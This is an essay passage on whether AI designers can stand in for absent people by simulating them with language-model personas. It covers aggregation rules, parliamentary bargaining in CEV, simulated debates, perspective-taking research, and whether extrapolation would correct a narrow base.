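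The designer also chooses how to combine several answers from the same persona. Language models' answers vary from run to run, so she may ask each persona repeatedly and keep its most common answer. Suppose ten personas each have a 60% chance of supporting a plan. With enough runs, each persona's most common answer will be "yes", so the designer will report 100% support. If she averages the runs instead, she will report about 60%.

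Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't correct its consistent mistakes about a group. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how real voters voted in three American presidential elections. The models got about 85% of individual votes right, but their estimates of some groups' vote shares were off by 10 points or more. Taking the majority of repeated answers didn't reduce these errors, and telling the model to be fair could double the error for a group.

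### Weighting by intensity

Head counts don't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the hospital example, the designer could have each persona give 10 to its first choice, 0 to its last, and a score in between to the middle one. With the same rankings, any of the three plans can then win, depending on the middle scores.

| Score of each persona's second choice | A | B | C | Winner |
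|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives it 6 | 40 | 62 | 42 | B |
| Everyone gives it 1 | 40 | 27 | 32 | A |
| The two who favor B give C 9, and everyone else gives B 1 | 40 | 27 | 48 | C |

When scores are added up, a compromise can win if people find it nearly as good as their favorite. Adding scores therefore uses information that rankings leave out, but only if the scores reflect how strongly people feel. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-6-sol's personas rate two opposing policies separately from 0 to 2, more than 99% of the personas gave both policies at least 1 on seven of the eight questions, so the ratings provide little information about who feels strongly.

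It is also unclear whether everyone should use the same range. A night nurse who would lose her job has more at stake than a visitor who finds robots unpleasant, and putting both on a 0–10 scale hides this. If the nurse gets a wider range, the designer has to decide how much wider. Newberry and Ord describe the danger of having no limit. If someone gives even a tiny probability to a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a human, that theory can dominate all her decisions. An extreme persona could dominate a panel in the same way.

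### Bargaining in an imaginary parliament

Bargaining lets people use their influence on what matters most to them, without anyone having to compare their feelings on a common scale. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a version of this for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates make deals and vote. They believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Because the delegates expect a lottery, even a large majority has a reason to bargain with small minorities, whose preferred options could otherwise win.

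Newberry and Ord show how the method can change the result with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, which favors the pie. She gives 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, which favors the linguine, and 10% to one that counts all animals, which favors the curry. She gives the remaining 20% to a rule that forbids pork and permits either of the other dishes. If Kira follows her most likely theory, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. In the parliament, the delegates would probably settle on the curry, since none of them strongly objects to it.

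The nine personas could bargain in the same way. If they vote for their favorites, the lottery gives A a 4/9 chance, C 3/9 and B 2/9. When everyone gives their second choice 6 points, A's supporters expect 5.8 points from the lottery and C's supporters expect 4.7. Both groups do better by agreeing on B, which guarantees them 6. When everyone gives their second choice 1 point, neither group will accept B, and A wins with four votes.

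Arbital's entry on CEV mentions the parliamentary model as a way of letting strong preferences count for more. It suggests that a vegan wouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small minority that cared intensely should be able to prevent it.

The same feature could give power to people who want to hurt others. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Because the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, even a few votes for this outcome are a serious threat.

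Yudkowsky gives a numerical version in a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1 to an ordinary person, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. Her delegate should accept any deal worth more than −0.01, including one that gives the fanatics all the world's resources in return for leaving her alone. If hell is 1,000 times as bad, the lottery is worth −9.01, and her delegate should accept a guaranteed punishment worth −9 to avoid the lottery. Cederborg describes this outcome, in which almost every delegate votes for a lesser punishment that almost nobody wants.

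Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was reason enough not to start negotiations from a lottery. He added that anyone who can't reliably notice such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't fit to implement CEV. According to Cederborg, the entry had described the parliamentary version since 2016, so the rule's supporters overlooked its worst consequence for years.

Simply removing the lottery would let a bare majority do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. This would remove the fanatics' threat. But it would also discount a victim's wish to see her attacker punished, unless the attacker approved, so designers would have to decide how broadly to apply the rule.

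Designers who simulate a parliament could avoid the problem by leaving the fanatics out, but the same freedom would let them leave out anyone whose demands were awkward. They also have to decide how much to settle in each vote. Newberry and Ord explain that if a parliament votes on each matter separately, delegates can't concede something they care little about in return for something they care about a lot. Voting on everything at once allows such trades but makes the decision impossibly complicated.

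### Debate and summary as ways of combining views

Designers can also combine views without a formal rule, by having the personas discuss a question until they reach a position. Jang and colleagues cite Plurals, a 2025 system by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which several personas deliberate, with the personas based on an American election survey. The designer has to choose which personas take part, how many rounds they have and what each one sees.

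Jang and colleagues tested how much such a debate depends on its participants. They had six personas debate a policy question, with three on each side. Each persona spoke once in each of three rounds and could read everything said so far. After each round, the researchers privately asked each persona which side it was on. With GPT-6-sol, between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides, and on six of the seven questions the even split became a clear majority.

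Other rooms held only personas who started on the same side. On six of the seven questions, rooms that began all in favor, evenly split or all against ended with similar levels of support, sometimes with a majority for a position nobody had held at the start. With GPT-4.1-mini, rooms that began unanimously against looser limits on housing loans ended with an average of 4.3 of the six personas in favor, compared with 3.8 in rooms that began unanimously in favor. The starting split did affect the result in some cases, particularly on climate technology.

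Most of the movement seems to have come from personas talking themselves into a position. Hearing other arguments wasn't the main cause, because in five of the six models the rooms ended with almost the same result when each persona could see only its own earlier statements. The personas influenced one another slightly, by about a third of a persona per room, and mostly on one question. Asking the survey question again without any discussion changed 16% of answers but left the rooms close to evenly split, so asking again doesn't explain the movement.

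Adding one line to the prompt, stating which side each persona supported at the start, had a much larger effect. Hardly any of GPT-6-sol's personas then changed sides.

The researchers then used the same debate format with their personas from the 2017 nuclear reactor poll. Among real panel members who took a side, 59.3% supported finishing the reactors before three days of deliberation and 59.2% did afterward. In the simulated debates, all six models ended with a majority against, with support ranging from 31% to 49%. When the first-round prompt reminded each persona of the real person's original answer, five of the six models ended with a majority in favor.

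Most personas kept to the side they had been given, so that reversal doesn't show that the reminder made the debate more realistic. The real session also had expert presentations and moderators, which the simulation lacked. But a designer could reverse the result of such a debate by including or omitting the reminder, and a reader of the transcript might see nothing wrong. Two other language models rated GPT-6-sol's earlier policy debates as respectful and increasingly responsive, and debates where nobody changed sides scored at least as well as the others on all but one measure.

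Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments rather than to predict opinion. Their personas nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave during a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. But the researchers had no human data on arguments, so they couldn't check whether the personas raised the points real people would.

A summary gives the designer, or the model that writes it, even more freedom than a debate. All of these sentences are true of the nine personas in the hospital example:

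- "The largest group wants robots to replace the night nurses."
- "Most people want the night nurses to stay."
- "Two-thirds would rather have some robots than none."

The first sentence favors plan A, the second counts against it, and the third counts against plan C. A reader who has the rankings behind a vote count can apply a different rule and see whether the winner changes. A summary follows no stated rule, so the reader can check it only against the individual answers.

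Summaries can also change the views personas express. In the reactor simulation, the personas read a short summary of each side's case before the debate. Support for finishing the reactors fell in five of the six models, by up to 28 points. In the real panel, support rose by about 2 points after members had studied their own materials.

### Conclusions that survive a change of rule

A defender of simulation could reply that reasonable aggregation methods usually give the same result on important matters and differ only on close calls. Some evidence supports this. Qi and colleagues describe earlier work by Majumdar and colleagues that compared AI-generated choices with human ones under several aggregation methods. The AI-generated and human collective results matched more consistently than the individual choices did.

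CEV relies on a similar idea. According to Arbital, nearly everyone's extrapolated volition would probably oppose being turned into paperclips but would not agree on pizza toppings, and the AI should leave matters like toppings alone. However, leaving a matter alone favors those who prefer the status quo. If the hospital acts only on broad agreement, it may keep plan C, the existing arrangement, although six of the nine personas prefer B. Plan B would just meet a two-thirds threshold but miss a 70% one.

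Designers can test whether a conclusion depends on the rule by choosing a list of reasonable rules in advance and applying all of them. In the hospital example, no plan wins under all four rules, but a broader conclusion holds under all of them. If the designer asks only whether the night nurses should stay, the personas say yes by 5 to 4, and every rule in the table gives the same answer because there are only two options.

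She should also vary the personas' weights. One more persona who favors A would produce a tie on whether the nurses should stay, and two more would reverse the result. But if she adds a plan D, to close the ward at night, and every persona ranks it last, D loses under all four rules, whatever the weights.

However, unanimous agreement doesn't always determine the result. In the scanner example, all three personas preferred the new scanner to the used one, but the used one still won after a series of votes. A designer who votes on pairs in sequence should therefore check that no rejected option is better for everyone than the winner.

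This kind of test works only if the personas disagree as much as people do. In the Korean survey, almost all of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred flexible work to higher leave benefits, so all four rules and almost any set of weights would lead to that conclusion, even though 39% of real Koreans disagreed.

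## Can well-meaning designers see which perspectives they have left out?

No method of combining answers can include people the designers never simulated. Designers who care about everyone would presumably add a missing group once they noticed it, so its inclusion depends largely on whether they can notice the gap just by thinking carefully about other people's lives.

### The case for imagination

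The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that imagination can achieve much of what democratic discussion does. Political disputes mix facts with values, so people need to hear one another's reasons as well as count votes. But if each person in a country of 10 million spoke for one minute, hearing them all would take 19 years.

Goodin (2000), in *Democratic Deliberation Within*, looks for a solution in how ordinary conversation works. Speakers leave much unsaid. When a nurse says, "You try explaining that to a family at three in the morning," her listeners understand her only by picturing the ward and the family. Listeners also think of objections before anyone raises them. So even in a small meeting, much of the deliberation happens in people's heads, and those present have to imagine anyone affected who is absent.

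Goodin wants citizens to do more of this deliberately. In Goodin's later book on the subject, citizens imagine themselves in the position of people they have heard or read about and ask what those people would say about a proposal. Ralston compares this to the philosopher John Dewey's account of deliberation as a rehearsal in the imagination.

*When Does Deliberation Begin* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003), a study of a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue, provides some evidence that private reflection matters. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information, largely by thinking to themselves, than during the formal discussion. This was only one jury, and a change of attitude isn't necessarily an improvement. The jurors also had information to reflect on, and if it had left out an affected group, they would have been less likely to think of that group.

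Goodin accepts that people may not bother to imagine others, or may imagine them wrongly, so he treats imagination as an addition to public debate and elections, not a replacement. He also thinks imagination needs good material, which can come from novels and films as well as from contact with people of different backgrounds.

Designers of a simulation are also more likely to miss a perspective because there are few of them, whereas Goodin spreads the imagining over millions of citizens. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of thinking about how a policy affects wheelchair users who live alone. Among 10,000 citizens, about 100 will think of it, and some of them may write to a newspaper. Among ten designers, there is about a 90% chance that nobody will think of it. The risk is probably higher if the designers have similar backgrounds, since they will tend to overlook the same things.

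### What a real exchange adds

The philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed that people test a moral rule by asking whether they could want everyone to follow it, which a person can apparently do alone. Habermas (1998) objects that this assumes each of us can imagine being in everyone else's situation. That might be possible if people had similar lives and interests, but they understand themselves through different traditions, so someone who tests a rule alone will test it against their own idea of a good life.

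Habermas's alternative, discourse ethics, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as a participant in a practical discussion. Each person has to judge the norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world. Taking part also protects people from having others distort their interests. If a designer says a night porter wants shorter hours, the porter can reply that he wants predictable hours so he can take his son to school. Others can question his account too, since Habermas leaves everyone's view of their own interests open to criticism.

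This principle refers to what people *could* accept, so it might seem to allow replacing them in the discussion with a perfect simulator. One reply is that somebody has to know that the simulator is right, and the person it portrays is usually the best judge. But this reply gets weaker as simulators improve.

Another reply applies even to a perfect simulator. Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, refers to the philosopher Niko Kolodny's distinction between correspondence, where decisions match what people want, and contributory influence, where people's wishes help to bring the decisions about. A perfect simulator could give porters the policy they want without giving them any influence over it. If the porters changed their minds, the policy would not change unless the designers chose to run the simulation again.

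But Habermas's standard is very demanding. Almost no real discussion of a public matter includes everyone it affects, so parliaments fall short of the standard just as simulations do.

Young (1997) argues in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* that people cannot exchange standpoints at all. One of her examples is Oregon's plan to ration publicly funded health care. Telephone interviewers asked people to imagine living with various conditions, and many able-bodied respondents said they would rather be dead than blind or in a wheelchair. People who live with these conditions usually disagree. The respondents had imagined losing abilities that their present lives depended on, while a long-time wheelchair user has built a life without those abilities.

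Young argues that each person's standpoint comes from a particular history and social position. If I imagine myself in your place, I bring my own history, so I learn how I would feel there and may mistake that for how you feel. Respect therefore requires me to accept that I don't know your point of view, and to ask you about it and listen.

If outsiders couldn't understand a standpoint at all, though, asking wouldn't help either. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity and Practical Agency* argues that people need both what they share and what separates them to recognize one another. La Caze (2008), in *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other*, finds problems with Young's account of the right attitude to others, which Young compares to wonder and to giving a gift.

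A weaker version of Young's argument survives these criticisms and is enough to worry a designer. Imagination is a poor guide to people whose lives differ from yours in ways that matter to the decision, unless you have already learned a lot from them. Persona prompting isn't quite the exchange of places that Young criticizes, because the model draws on what many other people have written. But some of that writing may contain outsiders' stereotypes, and the designer still relies on her own imagination to decide whom to simulate and what to ask.

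### Permission to speak for other people

*The Problem of Speaking for Others* (Alcoff, 1991) begins with Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote semi-fictional first-person accounts of Native Canadian women's lives. Alcoff notes that nobody had questioned Cameron's intentions, but at a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to step aside because her books disempowered Native authors, and she agreed.

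Alcoff examines two objections to this kind of writing. One is that a speaker's social position affects the meaning and truth of what she says, and whether listeners take her seriously. The other is that when privileged people have spoken for less privileged people, they have often made those people's oppression worse. In 1989, President George H. W. Bush declared that the Panamanian people wanted their ruler, Manuel Noriega, out. He then planned an invasion of Panama.

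The claim about truth is controversial, because a sighted designer and a blind one could make the same true statement about blind voters. It's easier to accept that a speaker's position affects which mistakes she is likely to make. The claim about harm doesn't depend on whether the speaker is accurate. A city with a convincing panel of simulated deaf residents might see no reason to pay for sign-language interpreters at its meetings.

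Alcoff points out that groups have no clear boundaries, which makes it hard for people to speak only for their own group, even if that might seem safer. She is Panamanian American, with one white and one mestizo parent, and belongs to several groups without fitting neatly into any. A design team that hires a deaf colleague will probably notice more of what it has left out, but a colleague who lost her hearing at 50 may know little about growing up with sign language.

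Speaking only for yourself has a different drawback. Alcoff describes a well-known theorist invited by her university to discuss the politics of postmodernism. He explained that, as a white man, he couldn't speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and lectured on architecture instead. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), a set of lecture notes on the essay, lists Alcoff's objections to this kind of retreat. Retreating may come from a wish to avoid criticism, and it can abandon people who aren't in a position to speak for themselves. A designer who refused to simulate anyone outside her team would avoid misrepresenting outsiders but might forget about them.

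Permission to speak for someone helps, but even an authorized speaker has to interpret what that person wants. Alcoff at least chose her speaker when she authorized her partner to speak for her in a hospital delivery room. She observes, though, that people who are spoken for can rarely give permission or control what the speaker does.

Permission can also be tacit. Townsend and Lupin note that someone can become a group's spokesperson by taking on the role without anyone objecting. People can't authorize a persona that portrays them in this way if they don't know it exists. Townsend and Lupin also describe cases where others treat someone as a group's spokesperson even though neither that person nor the group accepts this. Officials could easily treat a persona the same way, even if its designer had warned them not to.

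Alcoff's guidelines say that anyone thinking of speaking for others should examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, accept accountability for it, and look at its likely effects. Designers can attempt the first two alone, but accountability requires someone who can object. The guidelines also assume that speakers know whom they are speaking for, so they are less useful for finding people the designers never thought of.

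### Does trying to take someone's perspective make people more accurate?

Whether people can understand others by imagining themselves in their place is partly a factual question. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) report 25 experiments that compared people instructed to do this with a control group given no such instruction. When they described some of the tests to 336 people, about two-thirds predicted that the instruction would improve accuracy.

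In the first 15 experiments, participants tried to identify strangers' emotions from faces, postures or photographs of eyes, distinguish real smiles from fake ones, and detect lies. In most of the next nine, romantic partners, or strangers who had just had a short conversation, guessed each other's tastes and opinions.

The instruction did not consistently improve accuracy. Over all 25 experiments, it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, which is a small effect, and most individual experiments showed no significant difference. Perspective taking made people worse at spotting fake smiles in one experiment and better in the next.

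Participants who were told to take someone's perspective tried harder and, on a test of whether they assumed that others knew what they knew, became less self-centered. But setting aside your own view improves accuracy only if you replace it with something better. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately by assuming they agreed on everything. A designer could likewise stop assuming that care workers think as she does without getting a more accurate picture of their views.

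The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Beforehand, some predictors spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

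| What the predictor did | Average error, in scale points | Predictions exactly right, out of 20 | Predictions they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 1.15–1.21 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking clearly helped, although the predictors still had to turn their partners' answers from words into numbers. But people who asked about half the statements improved on that half and did no better than the control group on the rest. The statements were largely unrelated, and an answer might have revealed more on more closely related subjects.

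The predictors seemed hardly aware of how much asking had helped. Those who asked were far more accurate than those who only imagined, but all the groups were about equally confident. A designer's confidence that she understands other people may therefore be a poor guide to whether she needs to ask them.

These experiments have limits as evidence about designers because they tested brief instructions, not months of study, and participants judged individuals instead of whole groups. The control groups were also trying to work out what someone thought or felt, so the results don't show that people understand nothing about each other without asking.

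Later work qualifies the findings slightly. *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others' Feelings* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2019) reports six studies with 1,347 Americans. People who said they habitually took others' perspectives were somewhat better at recognizing emotions, with a correlation of 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Such people may just pay more attention to others, so the correlation doesn't show that imagining someone else's view improves accuracy. Recognizing sadness in a video is also different from knowing what an unseen stranger thinks about hospital staffing.

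*Through a looking glass darkly*, a later review by two of the researchers behind the 25 experiments, concludes that perspective taking is likely to help only in very specific circumstances. *Perspective Taking and Mind Reading Accuracy*, the abstract of a talk at ERIM, a Dutch research institute, describes a more successful method, in which people think at the same level of abstraction as an observer. Feedback can also help, according to *Lifting the curse of knowing* (2021), but designers don't get any if they never hear from the people they simulate.

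Greater sympathy may not correct a designer's mistakes. *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases* (2020) reports that taking American Indians' perspectives, in a museum and a laboratory, increased people's empathy but did not reduce their bias. Incentives don't reliably correct mistakes either. Elected officials can lose their jobs for misreading the public, yet Lafont cites research by Broockman and Skovron that found a wide gap between what officials think their constituents want and what those constituents actually want.

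### Omissions that a designer can and can't name

Eyal and colleagues distinguish between using what you already know about people and learning more about them. A politician who imagines citizens' lives before proposing a policy might remember something she already knows about their attitudes, even if her beliefs about them don't become more accurate. This distinction helps explain why some omissions are easier to correct than others.

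Suppose a designer is simulating reactions to a plan to replace a hospital's night nurses with robots. She knows that some patients would object on religious grounds to dying with only a machine beside them, but she dismisses their perspective because she thinks they are too few to matter. She also leaves out deaf patients who read lips and couldn't understand a robot without lips. She hasn't noticed their perspective because she has never connected deaf people with this decision. If a colleague asks whom she left out, she can name only the religious patients and defend her decision to exclude them.

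A designer with room for 100 personas instead of 20 has less reason to exclude perspectives she dismisses, such as those of the religious patients. Their answers may persuade her to keep a nurse on call for dying patients. She could still ignore those answers, but a colleague who saw them could ask her why.

Adding more personas may not bring in the perspectives a designer hasn't noticed. Suppose 50 perspectives matter to the decision and she can think of 30. She can cover those with 30 personas. Using 300 could give her ten versions of each, but the other 20 perspectives would still be missing.

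A designer might include some perspectives she has overlooked by luck if she bases the personas on records of real people. If 2% of the population is deaf, 100 randomly chosen records have an 87% chance of including at least one deaf person. This works only if the records mention hearing. The deaf persona also needs a chance to explain the problem. If the question allows only yes or no, the designer will see one more "no" and won't learn about lip-reading.

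She could also ask a language model whom else the plan might affect. The model has learned from far more people's writing than she could read, and it might well suggest deaf patients. She could still dismiss them or decide to include them, but she would no longer be overlooking them. This is an advantage of AI over a small team's imagination.

A model is less likely to suggest problems that few people have written about or that nobody has named. Many women experienced sexual harassment at work before activists gave it that name in the 1970s. A designer in 1960 could have listed a thousand secretaries without thinking to ask about harassment, but a real secretary could have described what her boss did even if she had no word for it.

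Designers also can't easily tell when a list is complete. They could borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose two people each list 20 perspectives without consulting one another. If 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25. Together they have named 24, so about one seems to be missing. If eight appear on both, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 8 = 50. They have named 32, so about 18 seem to be missing.

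The method assumes that a perspective is no more likely to appear on the second person's list because it appears on the first's. Two designers with similar backgrounds will break this assumption, because they tend to think of the same people. Their lists will overlap heavily and look nearly complete even if both have overlooked the same 20 groups. A second list from someone with a very different life is a better check, although both people may still miss the same things.

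### People who cannot attend

Designers can argue in their defense that real assemblies leave people out too. A randomly chosen jury of 15 has only a 26% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 2% of the population, while a designer who has thought of the group can add a simulated member. No assembly can seat infants or people who will be born next century. According to the publisher's summary of Goodin's book, imagination can make deliberation "more expansive across time and distance".

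If designers don't guess at the views of people who can't attend, they may not consider those people at all, so Alcoff's argument against staying silent applies. A simulated resident of the year 2150 could remind designers that nuclear waste will still be dangerous then, which they already know but might not have been thinking about. The reminder can be useful even if the persona's opinions are nothing like those of real people in 2150.

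An AI's simulation of future people is weak evidence of what they will want. One designer could portray a resident of 2150 as grateful for cheap energy, and another could portray the same resident as furious about the waste. Nobody can survey those residents now to check which portrayal is more accurate. Designers therefore have more freedom in portraying future people than living people, whose actual answers could prove a portrayal wrong.

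The defense doesn't apply to people who could answer for themselves, such as Portuguese care workers. Asking them takes time and money, so a designer might reasonably start with a simulation, but she can't say they are impossible to reach.

A real assembly can also reveal perspectives that its organizers never noticed, because each member brings all her attributes, not only the ones she was selected for. Like 100 random records, a random assembly of 100 people has an 87% chance of including someone from any given group that makes up 2% of the population, even one the organizers have never thought of. For example, a woman chosen for her age and region can tell the organizers that she is deaf and couldn't lip-read a robot. She still has to speak up, though, and a strict agenda may give her no opportunity.

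A designer could combine the two by having such an assembly consider simulated future people. The living members could then at least dispute how she had portrayed their grandchildren.

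## Would a better extrapolation correct the designers' choices?

Designers who overlook deaf patients today might not overlook them after long reflection with all the facts. The best defence of a narrow base relies on this possibility. On this view, the personas, the questions and the method of combining the answers don't have to be right at the start, as long as the designers' extrapolated selves can see what is wrong with them. Once the AI works out what the designers would want if they knew more, those better-informed designers would see that the list includes no deaf people and that the night porter's persona is a stereotype, and they would correct both.

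An ideal extrapolator could more plausibly correct the designers' choices than current models could. In Arbital's summary of CEV, extrapolated people know everything the AI knows. An AI that had read hospital complaints and deaf people's own writing could tell the designers about lip-reading even if no persona mentioned it. But if the designers' extrapolated selves learned about other people only from the personas, they would never hear about anyone missing from the list, and further reflection might just make them more confident.

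The defence works best for mistakes of fact. Some deaf patients can't understand a robot without lips, and designers who knew everything would know that. But well-informed people could still disagree about whether those patients' objections should outweigh the benefit of more day nurses.

### The initial dynamic

Yudkowsky designed CEV to correct its own starting assumptions. The programmers write the first procedure for extrapolating people's volitions, called the initial dynamic. Yudkowsky expects them to spend years testing and adjusting it, and it may also make some obvious improvements to itself. The AI then uses it to work out what procedure people would want instead, or more generally what code humanity would want the AI to run. The result replaces the initial dynamic, and could be a better extrapolator, a constitution, a legislature or something that isn't an AI at all. If the extrapolation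 shows that people wouldn't want the AI to act on their extrapolated volitions, the system replaces itself with something they would prefer or shuts down.

For this to work, the first version must not contain rules that are hard to remove. If a rule said that people who disagree must always compromise, for example, anyone who wanted to abolish it would first have to compromise on abolishing it. Yudkowsky also rejects starting with an AI that extrapolates each person separately and grants each one's wishes. No individual could then change the rules for how people affect one another, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. A collective procedure could later switch to an individual one, but not the other way round.

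A narrow base could widen, because ten designers could decide on reflection to extrapolate everyone, but a base can also shrink. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. Self-revision gives the people already in the base whatever they want on reflection, which may not include a say for anyone else. A few designers can keep everyone else out of a narrow base, while excluding anyone from a broad one would take something like a majority.

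### Where the revisions might end

Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers choose where this process starts, and that their choices could make a huge difference to humanity's future. Different reasonable starting points might all lead to the same final procedure, or they might lead to different ones, each stable because it is best by its own standards. The AI could survey the possible starting points to see whether one final procedure clearly stands out. If several remain, Yudkowsky would accept any that gave people a good place to live. He adds that even leaving everything to humanity doesn't free the programmers of responsibility, because that is also a decision.

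Two simple rules show how much can depend on this. Let *x* be a number from −1 to 1 that describes how the procedure treats people outside the base, where −1 means it ignores their wishes and 1 means it gives them an equal say. Each round of reflection replaces *x* with a new value, *x′*.

- Rule 1: *x′* = 0.5*x* + 0.3
- Rule 2: *x′* = *x* + 0.5*x*(1 − *x*²)

| Rounds of reflection | Rule 1, starting at −1 | Rule 1, starting at 1 | Rule 2, starting at −0.1 | Rule 2, starting at 0.1 |
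|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | −0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Under rule 1, every starting value converges to 0.6, because each round halves the remaining distance to it. Designers who began by ignoring everyone else would end up with the same attitude as designers who began by treating everyone equally. Under rule 2, reflection strengthens whatever attitude the designers started with, so a starting value of 0.1 ends at 1 and a starting value of −0.1 ends at −1.

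Nobody knows which rule moral reflection resembles, if either. Baum notes that some theorists expect all superintelligent beings to arrive at the same values, but says this remains to be seen.

Neither rule fully supports or refutes the defence of a narrow base. Under rule 1 the starting attitude doesn't affect the result, but the rule does. If the designers had written 0.1 into it instead of 0.3, every start would have ended at 0.2. Under rule 2 most errors in the starting attitude are harmless, since 0.1 and 0.9 both end at 1. The designers only need to start on the right side of zero, but in practice they wouldn't know where the dividing line was. If they can't tell which kind of rule they face, they have good reason to choose the start carefully, because under a rule like the second it could determine the outcome.

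Leaving the choice of goal to a later process doesn't make that choice less urgent either, according to *Making progress on the "what alignment target should be aimed at?" question*. In one of its examples, an AI defers to a political process that powerful governments have designed to preserve the current balance of power. Such a process could easily work like rule 2.

### Why designers can't "let the AI figure it out"

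Baum wants designers to settle standing, measurement and aggregation at the outset. Baum says they can't "let the AI figure it out", because how the AI later reconsiders these choices depends on how the designers set it up. Similarly, before people can vote on who should have the vote, someone must decide who votes on that.

Yudkowsky agrees that the process needs a definite starting point. But Baum's argument doesn't show that the starting choices will last. In Baum's example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them, so a narrow electorate replaced its own rule about who had standing. Defenders of a narrow base expect the extrapolated designers to do the same.

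However, women had campaigned for the vote for decades, and the men who opposed them had to live with them. People who are only simulated can't campaign. The extrapolated designers might know that a night porter wants a say, but he can't pressure them to give him one.

Some starting choices also prevent the people they exclude from ever existing. Baum imagines a superintelligent AI that acts on the extrapolated volition of present-day humans, who turn out to prefer staying as they are. Whether technologically enhanced "posthumans" ever exist could then depend on whether the AI's designers gave them standing at the start. If they never exist, later revisions can't take their objections into account.

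A "better" extrapolation also depends on a starting definition of "better". Yudkowsky points out that an AI can't select for wisdom without a definition of wisdom, and the first definition has to come from people as they are now. Those people can then ask what definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, and repeat the question as their judgment improves. With a narrow base, the first definition comes from the designers. If they think a wise person always sets aside anger, their extrapolated selves may discount an angry patient's complaint, and may not see this as a mistake.

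Baum notes that designers who have chosen between solitary and group reflection must still decide how long it lasts and what happens to any contradictions that remain. Reflection can also lead to conclusions that most people would reject. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence can harm people but can't benefit them. He concludes that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. Baum thinks Benatar's views were probably better before this reflection.

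This is only one case, and a philosopher's career is very different from ideal extrapolation. But extrapolating from a small group gives less protection against such conclusions. If one of ten designers reaches a view like Benatar's, the other nine may have heard the same arguments and be persuaded too. CEV would act on the view only if billions of people who started from very different beliefs broadly agreed with it.

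### If the simulation were perfect

If the AI's model of every absent person contained everything true about her, including what she would want after years of reflection, the designers would lose much of their power. They would no longer write personas or choose their attributes, and they couldn't leave out a deaf patient by forgetting about deaf people.

A narrow base with perfect models of the absent people would contain the same information as a broad base, which also relies on models. The absent people might therefore seem to be effectively included in the narrow base.

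An AI can know what people want without giving their wishes any weight, just as a company can know what its customers think of a price rise and still raise its prices. If the procedure extrapolates the wishes of a broad group, its rules count a change in any one member's extrapolated wishes, although one person will rarely change the result. If it extrapolates only the designers' wishes, a change in anyone else's counts only if the designers' extrapolated selves want it to.

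Suppose those extrapolated selves score a plan by combining their own view with everyone else's:

score = *w* × (designers' own view) + (1 − *w*) × (everyone else's view).

Views range from −1 (against) to 1 (in favor), and the plan goes ahead if their weighted average is above zero. The designers are all against it (−1). Everyone else averages 0.8, with 90% in favor and 10% against. The plan then goes ahead only if the designers' weight, *w*, is below 0.44. Perfect simulation would get the 0.8 right, but it wouldn't determine *w*.

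A defender could reply that caring designers would, on reflection, count themselves as ten people among billions. If they also chose the same method of combining everyone's wishes, the two bases would give the same result. The choice of base therefore matters only if the designers would treat other people's wishes differently than a broad base would. Treating them differently might sometimes be an improvement, for instance if most people turned out to be cruel, but it is a power that only the designers would have.

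Perfect knowledge of people's wishes also doesn't determine how to combine them. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* assumes a flawless description of what each person wants, then examines what type of person would gain disproportionate power. Its example is an AI that rescales everyone's preference scores to have the same variance (a measure of spread) and maximizes the total.

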